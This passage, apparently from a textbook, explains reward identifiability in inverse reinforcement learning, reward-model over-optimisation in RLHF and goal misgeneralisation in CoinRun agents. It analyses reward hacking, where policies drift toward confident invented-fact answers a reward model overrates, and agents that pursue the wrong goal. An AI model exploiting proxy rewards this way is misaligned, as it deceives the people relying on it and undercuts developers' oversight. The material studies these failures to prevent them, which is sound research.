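A learner can estimate the expert's policy by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state, and the estimate approaches the true policy as demonstrations accumulate. Once the learner knows the policy, further demonstrations from the same environment add nothing. But many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. As Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a constant reward fits any behaviour, because every policy is optimal when the reward is the same everywhere.

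Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, counted the remaining freedom for an expert who acts partly at random but favours better actions. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward that depends on state and action consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. In a maze with 49 positions and 5 actions, that leaves 49 of the 245 numbers free. Cao and colleagues proved that the rewards consistent with a policy $\pi$ are exactly those of the form

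$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s'),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how random the expert is and $v$ can be any function of the state. Each choice of $v$ is a different hypothesis about the future return the expert expects from each state. An expert may take an action because it pays now or because it leads somewhere good, and the policy alone does not separate these reasons.

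### Potential shaping

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied changes of the form

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the potential $\Phi$ is any function of the state that equals zero wherever the task ends. Along a path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ the added terms sum to

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0),$$

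because every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The change therefore shifts the return of every path from a given starting state by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. The sum does not involve $\tau$, so this holds for any dynamics.

Designers add such terms deliberately to reward progress towards a distant goal. If they give a bonus for each step towards the goal but no penalty for steps away, an agent can collect more reward by walking back and forth than by reaching the goal. A bonus derived from a potential removes that incentive. Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve optimal policies when nothing more is known about the environment.

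### Opposite rewards that fit the same demonstrations

Other ambiguities do harm when the dynamics change. Suppose that an agent chooses once between two actions. In training, action A leads to state X or state Y with equal chance, and action B gives a reward of 0.4. The true reward is 1 for X and 0 for Y, but the learner has inferred the reverse. Action A has an expected reward of 0.5 under both reward functions, so an optimal expert takes A under both. The choices of an expert who makes mistakes don't distinguish them either. If the odds of choosing A over B are $e^{10 \times 0.1}$, for example, the expert takes A about 73% of the time under either one.

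In deployment, A always leads to Y. Under the learned reward, A is now worth 1, so the learner's policy takes A and receives nothing, although B would have paid 0.4. The regret is 0.4 after ten demonstrations and after ten billion. Smaller changes in the dynamics cost less:

| Chance that A leads to Y | True value of A | Value of A under the learned reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (training) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
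| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The deployment loss arises because the learner never sees the reward for Y, and the expert's choices depend only on the average of the rewards for X and Y. Missing coverage is not the cause, because the learner sees Y often. Half of the expert's choices of A in training lead to Y, so the density ratio for that outcome is only 2.

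A different guess might have done better, so a better method could avoid some of the 0.4. If both rewards are possible, this is the two-world problem from domain adaptation. A learner that takes A in deployment risks a regret of 0.4, and one that takes B risks 0.6. Taking A with probability 0.6 gives an expected regret of 0.24 in both worlds, and no learner can guarantee less from these demonstrations. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) belongs to a line of work that selects rewards to be robust to such ambiguity. This can limit the worst-case regret but cannot bring it below the minimum set by the ambiguity.

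### Which ambiguities matter when the dynamics change

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward leave each kind of data exactly the same, then asked whether those changes would alter the policy a learner computes. If they would not, the ambiguity in the reward is harmless for computing that policy.

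In a fixed environment, most of it is harmless. Demonstrations from an expert who sometimes takes every optimal action narrow the reward down to those with the same optimal actions, and an optimal policy requires nothing more. For two standard models of an expert who acts partly at random, Skalse and colleagues found that just two kinds of change go undetected. One is potential shaping. The other, which they call $S'$-redistribution, is any change that preserves the average

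$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(s,a)}\left[R(s,a,s')\right]$$

for every state and action. Swapping the rewards of X and Y is an example.

Potential shaping of this form remains harmless under new dynamics, but redistribution does not, because it preserves the average only for the old probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that the possible error has no limit. For any values chosen for the actions whose dynamics have changed, some reward fits the original demonstrations perfectly and gives those actions exactly those average rewards in the new environment. In the example, suppose X gives reward $x$ and Y gives reward $y$. The demonstrations require at most that $(x+y)/2 = 0.5$, and A is worth $L$ in deployment if $y = L$. Setting $x = 1 - L$ satisfies both equations for any $L$. The general proof is the same, since two different probability distributions always give two equations that have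 a joint solution.

Even a tiny change in the dynamics can therefore lead the learner to choose the wrong action. A reward of 10 for X and $-9$ for Y also fits the demonstrations. If the chance of Y rises from 0.50 to 0.51, A is worth 0.31 under that reward, so the learner switches to B, even though A is worth 0.49 under the true reward. A learner that favors small rewards would avoid such extremes, but that preference is an assumption about the expert and does not come from the demonstrations.

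Skalse and colleagues note that their theorem relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If a reward can depend only on the current state and action, redistribution is impossible. The example still works, however, if A itself gives a reward of 0 and the agent receives 1 on leaving X and 0 on leaving Y. With a discount factor above 0.8, A is still the better choice in training. The reversed reward is now a case of potential shaping, with $\Phi = 1$ at X, $\Phi = -1$ at Y and $\Phi = 0$ elsewhere. The average potential after A is zero in training, so the reward for A itself stays at zero. In deployment the average is $-1$, and shaping would have to lower the reward for A by $\gamma$ to remain harmless, but the learned reward has only one value for A, which is still zero. Cao and colleagues' formula has the same weakness, because the free function $v$ enters through the training dynamics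 $\tau$.

### Asking about the outcomes directly

A developer can resolve the ambiguity in this example by asking the expert to compare X with Y. If the true reward and its reverse are the only candidates, one honest answer rules out the reverse, and the learner takes B in deployment. If other rewards are possible, one answer may not be enough. For example, a reward of 0.55 for X and 0.45 for Y fits both the demonstrations and the answer, but would still make A the right choice in deployment.

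Repeated comparisons contain more information if people are less consistent when the options are close in value. In a common model, a person prefers X to Y with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(x - y)}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliable their answers are. With $\beta = 1$ and the true rewards, they pick X about 73% of the time, from which the learner can calculate that $x - y = 1$. The partly random expert's demonstrations show that $x + y = 1$, provided that the learner knows how random the expert is and what B pays. Together, these give $x = 1$ and $y = 0$. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version: unlimited comparisons of this kind between all possible fragments of behaviour, including single steps, determine the reward for every step that can happen in training. Steps that cannot happen there remain unconstrained.

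The proof works only if the person's rankings are inconsistent. Someone who always ranks X first, B second and Y last would give the same answers whether B's reward was 0.4 or 0.6, but an even chance of X or Y is better than B only if B's reward is 0.4. Perfectly consistent rankings can therefore give too little information to choose the best action, even in the original environment. Reward models for language models also learn from comparisons, but of texts rather than states.

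### Experts of unknown rationality

So far, the learner has known how the expert's reward leads to their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where the planner $p$ turns a reward $R$ into a policy and represents all of the person's reasoning and biases. The learner sees only the policy $p(R)$. Any reward is compatible with any policy, because some planner turns that reward into that policy.

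In the example, an expert who takes A may want X and choose well, or may dislike X and always choose the worst option available. These two experts act identically in every environment, so changing the dynamics does not help the learner tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a result by Everitt and co-workers that, for any policy the learner adopts, there is a reward under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible across all policies and rewards.

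Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out perverse experts. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Given any compatible pair, a short extra piece of code can compute the policy and build a trivial explanation from it, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and a planner that maximises immediate reward. The trivial pairs are therefore always close to the shortest possible. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also adds very little code. They argue that a realistic pair is longer because it has to specify human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and a realistic planner would need to reproduce the size of that effect for each kind of product.

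The claim about realistic pairs is a conjecture with qualitative support, and program length depends on the programming language. If brains actually compute behaviour from goals, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain their planner and reward, which would make the realistic pair about as short as the trivial ones. But its sign-reversed copy would be about as short, so choosing the shortest pair still would not distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

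A more promising reply is that modest assumptions may be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few assumptions about planner and reward would make it possible to infer the rest from data. They conclude that people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want. We can rule out the sign-reversed pair in the example by assuming only that a person shown X and Y usually picks the one they prefer, which the direct comparison already assumed. The expert may not need to be perfectly rational, either. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) extends its guarantees to experts who do not quite fit the assumed model, with an extra error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. More demonstrations from the same expert would not remove that error, but it is small if the expert is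 nearly optimal.

### Demonstrations from several environments

If the learner knows how the expert chooses, demonstrations in a second environment can supply the missing information. Suppose A leads to X with probability 0.8 in that environment. A is then worth 0.8 under the true reward and 0.2 under the reverse, so an optimal expert takes A under the first and B under the second, and a single demonstration is enough to distinguish the two rewards.

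Amin and Singh analysed a learner that can choose the environments in which it watches an optimal expert. Some ambiguity always remains, because adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number changes no behaviour in any environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They regard this ambiguity as a mere choice of units. Unless the reward is constant, a learner that can set the dynamics freely can eliminate all other ambiguity, and the number of environments it needs grows only like $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ for $d$ states and accuracy $\varepsilon$.

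A halving search shows how such a logarithm can arise. Rewards are scaled from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, and the expert chooses between a guaranteed state and a gamble that gives the best state with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. The choice shows whether the guaranteed state is worth more or less than $p$. If $p$ is set each time to the midpoint of the remaining range, ten choices locate the state's reward to within a thousandth. Few developers can set dynamics so freely. For a learner with a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh show that choosing the next one greedily is within logarithmic factors of the best possible strategy.

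Cao and colleagues proved that observing a partly random expert in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the expert's behavior in each environment determines the reward except for an unknown function of the state, so the two environments leave $2n$ unknowns. The reward for every state and action must be the same in both, which gives $nk$ equations. With two or more actions, there are at least as many equations as unknowns.

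Two discount factors can serve the same purpose. If the expert discounts at $\gamma'$ while the potential shaping uses $\gamma$, the added terms no longer cancel. They sum to

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (\gamma - \gamma')\sum_{t \ge 0} (\gamma')^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1}),$$

which depends on the path, so shaping that was invisible under one discount factor can change behaviour under the other. This works only if the expert's actions affect which of the relevant states they reach. In the version of the example where the agent collects its reward on leaving X or Y, A is worth $0.5\gamma$ under the true reward and under its reverse, so no discount factor distinguishes them. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three experts and to experts who differ only in their discount factors.

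Villin and colleagues turned these results about unlimited data into a guarantee for finite samples. Their learner has a fixed set of environments. It first requests demonstrations in each of them in turn, then in whichever one promises the most new information about the reward. After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, its regret in any new environment $P$ is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors in the first term, of order

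$$\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm} + g_\perp(P)\,B^2.$$

Here $d_U$ is the number of independent directions in which the available environments reveal the reward, $d_\star$ is a related measure of the difficulty of estimation, and $B$ limits the size of the reward's parameters. The quantity $g_\perp(P)$ measures how strongly good behaviour in $P$ depends on directions that none of the available environments reveal. The first term is estimation error. The second does not contain $n$ or $m$, and only a different set of environments can reduce it. In the example, raising the reward of X and lowering that of Y by the same amount is one unrevealed direction. It has no effect on behaviour in training but determines which action is best in deployment.

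The method was tested on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations, and the table gives its worst regret, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 environments it had not seen. In "uniformly diverse" training sets, rewards learned in one environment transfer poorly to all the others. In "arbitrarily diverse" sets, some pairs of environments are much more alike than others.

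| Method | Uniformly diverse set | Arbitrarily diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, two-phase selection | 2.93 | 13.63 |

When demonstrations came from a single environment, inferring a reward transferred slightly worse than copying the expert's actions. Using several environments accounted for nearly all of the improvement in the uniformly diverse sets, while the choice of environments mattered more in the arbitrarily diverse sets. A variant that skipped the initial round of demonstrations did even better, with 2.86 and 12.63.

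In a second test, on 100 random mazes, that variant needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. It often chose mazes with no route to any goal. An expert who cannot reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all the other positions give the same reward. These environments were small enough for exact computation, and the theory assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features. Villin and colleagues leave rewards represented by neural networks to future work.

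## Reward models in RLHF: optimisation moves responses away from the labelled data

Developers of language models also use comparisons to infer what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This second round of training causes a distribution shift because it changes which responses the reward model has to score, whereas in the inverse reinforcement learning examples, something outside the training process changed the environment.

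### The pipeline

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on example prompts and responses. The result is the reference policy $\pi_0$, which gives a probability $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$.
2. Sample two responses to each prompt from $\pi_0$, ask a person which is better, and train a reward model $\hat r$ on the answers.
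3. Starting from $\pi_0$, use reinforcement learning to train a policy $\pi$ that gets high rewards from $\hat r$.

The second step uses the same model of human choice as the earlier comparison of X with Y. If $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one, training minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_w) - \hat r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

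The third step maximises the predicted reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r(x, y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

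### How optimisation produces the shift

The policy that exactly maximises this objective is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$, so its density ratio to the reference policy grows exponentially with the predicted reward. If the reward model overrates a response, optimisation turns that error into a higher probability of the response. A better optimiser moves the policy further from the labelled responses, whereas in behaviour cloning compounding error shrank as the policy improved.

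Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses have a true reward of 0, such as confident answers with invented facts, but the reward model gives them 1. All other responses have a true reward of 0.5, which the reward model predicts correctly. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the overrated responses by $e^5 \approx 148$, which raises their share from 1% to 60%.

Best-of-$n$ sampling has the same effect without further training. A developer draws $n$ responses from $\pi_0$ and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. In the example, the developer keeps a response of the overrated type unless all $n$ are ordinary, so that type's share of the kept responses is $1 - 0.99^n$, or about 10% for $n = 10$ and 63% for $n = 100$.

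### The coverage coefficient

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound how much the reward model's error can grow. Let $P$ be the distribution of prompts and responses in the labelled data, $Q$ the distribution that the trained policy produces, and $e = \hat r - r$ the difference between the predicted and the true reward. With $w$ for the density ratio of $Q$ to $P$, the average error under the policy is

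$$\big|\mathbb{E}_Q[e]\big| = \big|\mathbb{E}_P[w\,e]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[e^2]}.$$

The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The χ² divergence is defined as $\chi^2(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)^2]$, and $w$ has an average of 1 under $P$, so $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2] = 1 + \chi^2(Q\|P)$. Writing $\theta$ for the policy's parameters, the result is

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_Q[e]\big| \le C(\theta)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[e^2]}, \qquad C(\theta) = \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(Q\|P)}.$$

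Tang and colleagues call $C(\theta)$ the coverage coefficient. It equals 1 if the policy's responses have the same distribution as the labelled ones. In the example, the mean squared error on the labelled distribution is $0.01 \times 1^2 = 0.01$, and its square root is 0.1.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Share of the overrated type | Predicted reward | True reward | $C(\theta)$ | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
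| Reference policy | 1% | 0.505 | 0.495 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 11% | 0.555 | 0.445 | 1.41 | 0.141 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.800 | 0.200 | 6.01 | 0.601 |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 0.998 | 0.002 | 9.96 | 0.996 |
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

In the last row, the error equals the bound, so no smaller bound in terms of these two quantities is possible. The bound is tight when the density ratio is proportional to the error, which means the policy moves to exactly the responses that the reward model gets wrong. For the reference policy, the bound is ten times the actual error of 0.01.

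For best-of-$n$ sampling, the coefficient is $C = n/\sqrt{2n-1}$ if no two responses tie in predicted reward. This is the root mean square of the density ratio, which is $nu^{n-1}$ for a response at quantile $u$ of predicted reward. For $n = 1{,}000$, $C$ is about 22, whatever the task. When prompts shift as well as responses, Tang and colleagues show that $C(\theta)$ is at most the product of one coefficient for the change in prompts and another for the change in responses.

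### When more comparisons help

In the example, the problem is ordinary estimation error enlarged by the shift, so more comparisons solve it. About 2% of random pairs contain at least one response of the overrated type, so 10,000 comparisons include roughly 200 such pairs. Once the reward model has learned that these responses are bad, the training error is zero. The coefficient for a policy that gives only this type is still 10, but it now multiplies a training error of zero.

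If the type has probability zero in the labelled data, $C(\theta)$ is infinite and the bound gives no information. The two-world argument then applies, because the same comparisons are compatible with a high or a low reward for the type. Language models rarely produce a probability of exactly zero because, as Ackermann and colleagues note, their output layer gives every possible response a positive probability. But the probability can be so small that the result is the same in practice, as with the one-in-a-million state.

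Systematically wrong labels also leave a loss that more comparisons cannot remove. Suppose annotators never notice the invented facts and prefer the confident answers. With more labels, the reward model learns this preference more precisely, but its mean squared error relative to the true reward stays at 0.01. Held-out comparisons by the same annotators would not reveal the error. Tang and colleagues note that developers typically cannot observe this error from preference labels, so they cannot simply calculate the bound for a real system.

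The loss can also persist if the class of reward models is too simple to represent human judgement, which Ackermann and colleagues argue is the normal case in RLHF. The mismatch is the same as in the example of the line and the parabola. Responses from $\pi_0$ correspond to the training range, and responses from the current policy correspond to the deployment range.

### Greedy and pessimistic policies

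Maximising a reward estimate can be unsafe even when the estimate is consistent. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study rewards that are linear functions of known features. They prove that in one problem with four possible responses, a greedy policy, which gives the response with the highest estimated reward, has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons $n$ above 1. On the same problem, a pessimistic policy has, with high probability, a regret of at most order $1/\sqrt n$.

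A simpler case shows how a greedy policy can fail. Suppose response A is worth 1 more than a standard response and response B is worth 1 less. People compare A with the standard response $n - 1$ times and B with it only once. B wins its one comparison with probability $1/(1+e) \approx 27\%$. When B wins, the maximum likelihood estimate of its reward is the highest value the method allows, so the greedy policy picks B, which is worth 2 less than A. The policy's expected regret stays near 0.54 however often people compare A with the standard response.

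Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method considers every reward function statistically compatible with the comparisons, calculates each policy's value under the one least favourable to it, and chooses the policy with the highest such value. One comparison leaves B's reward very uncertain, so the method picks A. In this example, B's share of the data shrinks as $n$ grows. If B's share were fixed, the greedy policy would eventually pick A too.

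Pessimism adds no information about responses that nobody has compared, so a pessimistic policy would avoid B even if B were the best response. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee is therefore weaker when the labelled data cover the best policy poorly, though it also holds relative to any other policy that the data cover well. For reward models that are not linear in fixed features, their error bound includes a term that does not go to zero as $n$ grows, and they leave open whether it can be removed.

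Calculating a worst case over all plausible reward functions is impractical for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy approximates this calculation, because it keeps the policy's responses among those the data cover.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as a policy optimises a learned reward. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, held out 10% for validation, and trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised policies from the GPT-3 series against the proxies and scored the responses with the gold model.

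The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty. The best-of-$n$ gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the derivative is zero. At twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, the gain has fallen to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), then confirmed its prediction up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

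Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent normal noise, the expected gold reward still rises with the proxy score, though more slowly. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variances, it rises by half a point for each point of proxy score. A fall requires something else, such as errors concentrated among the responses with the highest proxy scores, as in the example of the overrated type.

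Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and the constants changed smoothly with proxy size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Above that number, more comparisons raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

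Some newer methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and show a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4 and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. Correcting for response length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

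Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

They derive this by assuming that responses have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy within KL divergence $K$ of the reference can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The comparisons also limit the gain, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and the best of $m$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. Increasing $K$ beyond roughly $\log M$ brings no further gain, so developers should increase it only slowly as they collect more labels.

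Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ sampling reached with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 99.0% for $\log M$. The difference between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ was not statistically significant for that proxy, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

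Under the fitted law, increasing comparisons tenfold from 300,000 would add only about 30% as much reward as the increase from 600 to 300,000 did. The formula has no upper limit, but real reward models may have one, because a curve that levelled off above 300,000 comparisons could look the same over the tested range. The theoretical model also excludes generalisation from one response to another, which reward models depend on. In the experiments, the gold model replaced human annotators, and the researchers selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy.

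### Correcting the reward model

If the reward model's class is too simple, importance weighting can in principle fit it to the policy's current responses without new labels. The weight that Ackermann and colleagues use for a labelled pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}.$$

Developers can compute this density ratio exactly from the two language models' probabilities instead of estimating it. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, if the weights and losses are bounded, the weighted reward model's loss on the current policy's responses approaches the lowest loss that any model in its class can achieve as the number of comparisons grows. Their result does not guarantee that the policy becomes optimal.

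Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too much compute, so this method trains the policy in two or three stages. After each stage, it retrains the reward model with weights for the latest policy, and in the next stage the KL penalty applies to the distance from that policy instead of from $\pi_0$. The table gives the share of responses that a gold model preferred to the reference responses in each dataset. The standard method is RLHF with one reward model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) is one of the methods that train on comparisons directly.

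| Task and language model | DPO | Standard RLHF | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and small for chat, but the weights may explain little of either gain. If a policy doubles the probability of every token in a 50-token response, that alone multiplies the labelled pair's weight by about $10^{15}$. To avoid such extremes, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns $10^{15}$ into 1.035. Retraining therefore gave the labelled pairs nearly equal weight.

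In single runs with Pythia 1B, most of the improvement over standard RLHF also came from moving the reference point of the KL penalty. This change alone, with the same reward model, raised the share of comparisons won from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The clearest evidence for weighting itself comes from a small two-dimensional problem in which Ackermann and colleagues used the full weights. Three rounds produced a nearly optimal policy, while the standard method stopped improving early.

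Only the Pythia 1B summary results in the table average several runs, and no experiment used human annotators. In one test, GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The method also requires the probability of each labelled response under the policy that produced it, which a developer may not have for comparisons from other sources.

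### Whether a KL penalty is enough

The experiments give only limited support to Zhu and colleagues' case for a KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, not on the strength of the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on training settings. Ackermann and colleagues found that tuning the penalty improved standard RLHF, but not enough to match their corrected method.

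Even with a perfect reward model, a fixed penalty can leave a loss that more labels do not remove. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give a good response with reward 1 or a bad one with reward 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy still gives the bad response 12% of the time. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) describes this as a dilemma. A developer should weaken the penalty as labels accumulate, but with no penalty the optimal policy gives the same response every time, which is undesirable in a language model. The paper proposes adding a term that rewards varied responses, and proves that the resulting policy approaches the intended one at the rate $1/n$, assuming that people's preferences directly reflect the probabilities of an ideal language model.

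Kwa and co-workers raised a different objection in 2024. They proved that if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not rare enough, a policy can get an arbitrarily high predicted reward at a small KL divergence without being any better than the reference policy. Suppose that under $\pi_0$ the error exceeds any value $t \ge 1$ with probability $t^{-3}$. Errors above a million then have probability $10^{-18}$. A policy that gives such a response once in 1,000 times, and otherwise behaves like $\pi_0$, has an average error of more than 1,000. Its KL divergence is only

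$$0.001 \log\frac{0.001}{10^{-18}} + 0.999 \log 0.999 \approx 0.034 \text{ nats}.$$

If the errors are normally distributed, the argument behind Aouad and colleagues' limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ also applies to the error, so at the same KL divergence optimisation could raise the average error by at most about 0.26 standard deviations. Whether a KL penalty is enough therefore depends on the tail of the error distribution. Kwa and co-workers found that the reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, so the problem their theorem describes is mainly a concern for other sources of reward.

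A χ² penalty responds much more strongly to rare responses, because it averages the square of the density ratio. In the heavy-tailed example, $C(\theta)$ is about a million, so a penalty on it would rule out that policy. Tang and colleagues' bound also gives a reason to use one, since it implies that

$$\text{true reward} \ge \text{predicted reward} - C(\theta)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[e^2]}.$$

In the example of the overrated type, a policy that maximises the right-hand side gives that type about 7% of the time and has a true reward of 0.47. This is slightly worse than the reference policy's 0.495 but far better than the zero that results without a penalty. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan recommended a χ² penalty on similar grounds in 2025. But a developer would need to know the reward model's true training error to set the penalty's strength from this bound.

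Both penalties can be too strict because they measure how far the probabilities of responses have moved, not whether the reward model is wrong about the new ones. They can penalise a policy for switching to a writing style absent from the labelled data even if the reward model judges that style correctly. *Beyond RLHF* uses a generalised coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the mean squared reward error of any model in the class can grow between the labelled responses and those of the ideal policy. This coefficient can be finite even when the density ratio has no upper limit, if accuracy on the labelled responses guarantees accuracy on the ideal policy's responses. Whether it is finite depends on how the reward model generalises, which the labelled responses alone do not show.

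## Agents that learn the wrong goal in mazes and platform games

In RLHF, a policy can fail because the reward model misjudges responses unlike the ones people labelled. An agent can also fail in deployment even when every reward it received in training was correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this with simple video games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Language models can fail in similar ways, but it is easier to see what an agent is heading for in a game.

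### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching the coin ended the episode.

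In test levels with the coin in a random reachable place, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin in training, so more levels of the same kind would have given no evidence about which of the two the designers wanted.

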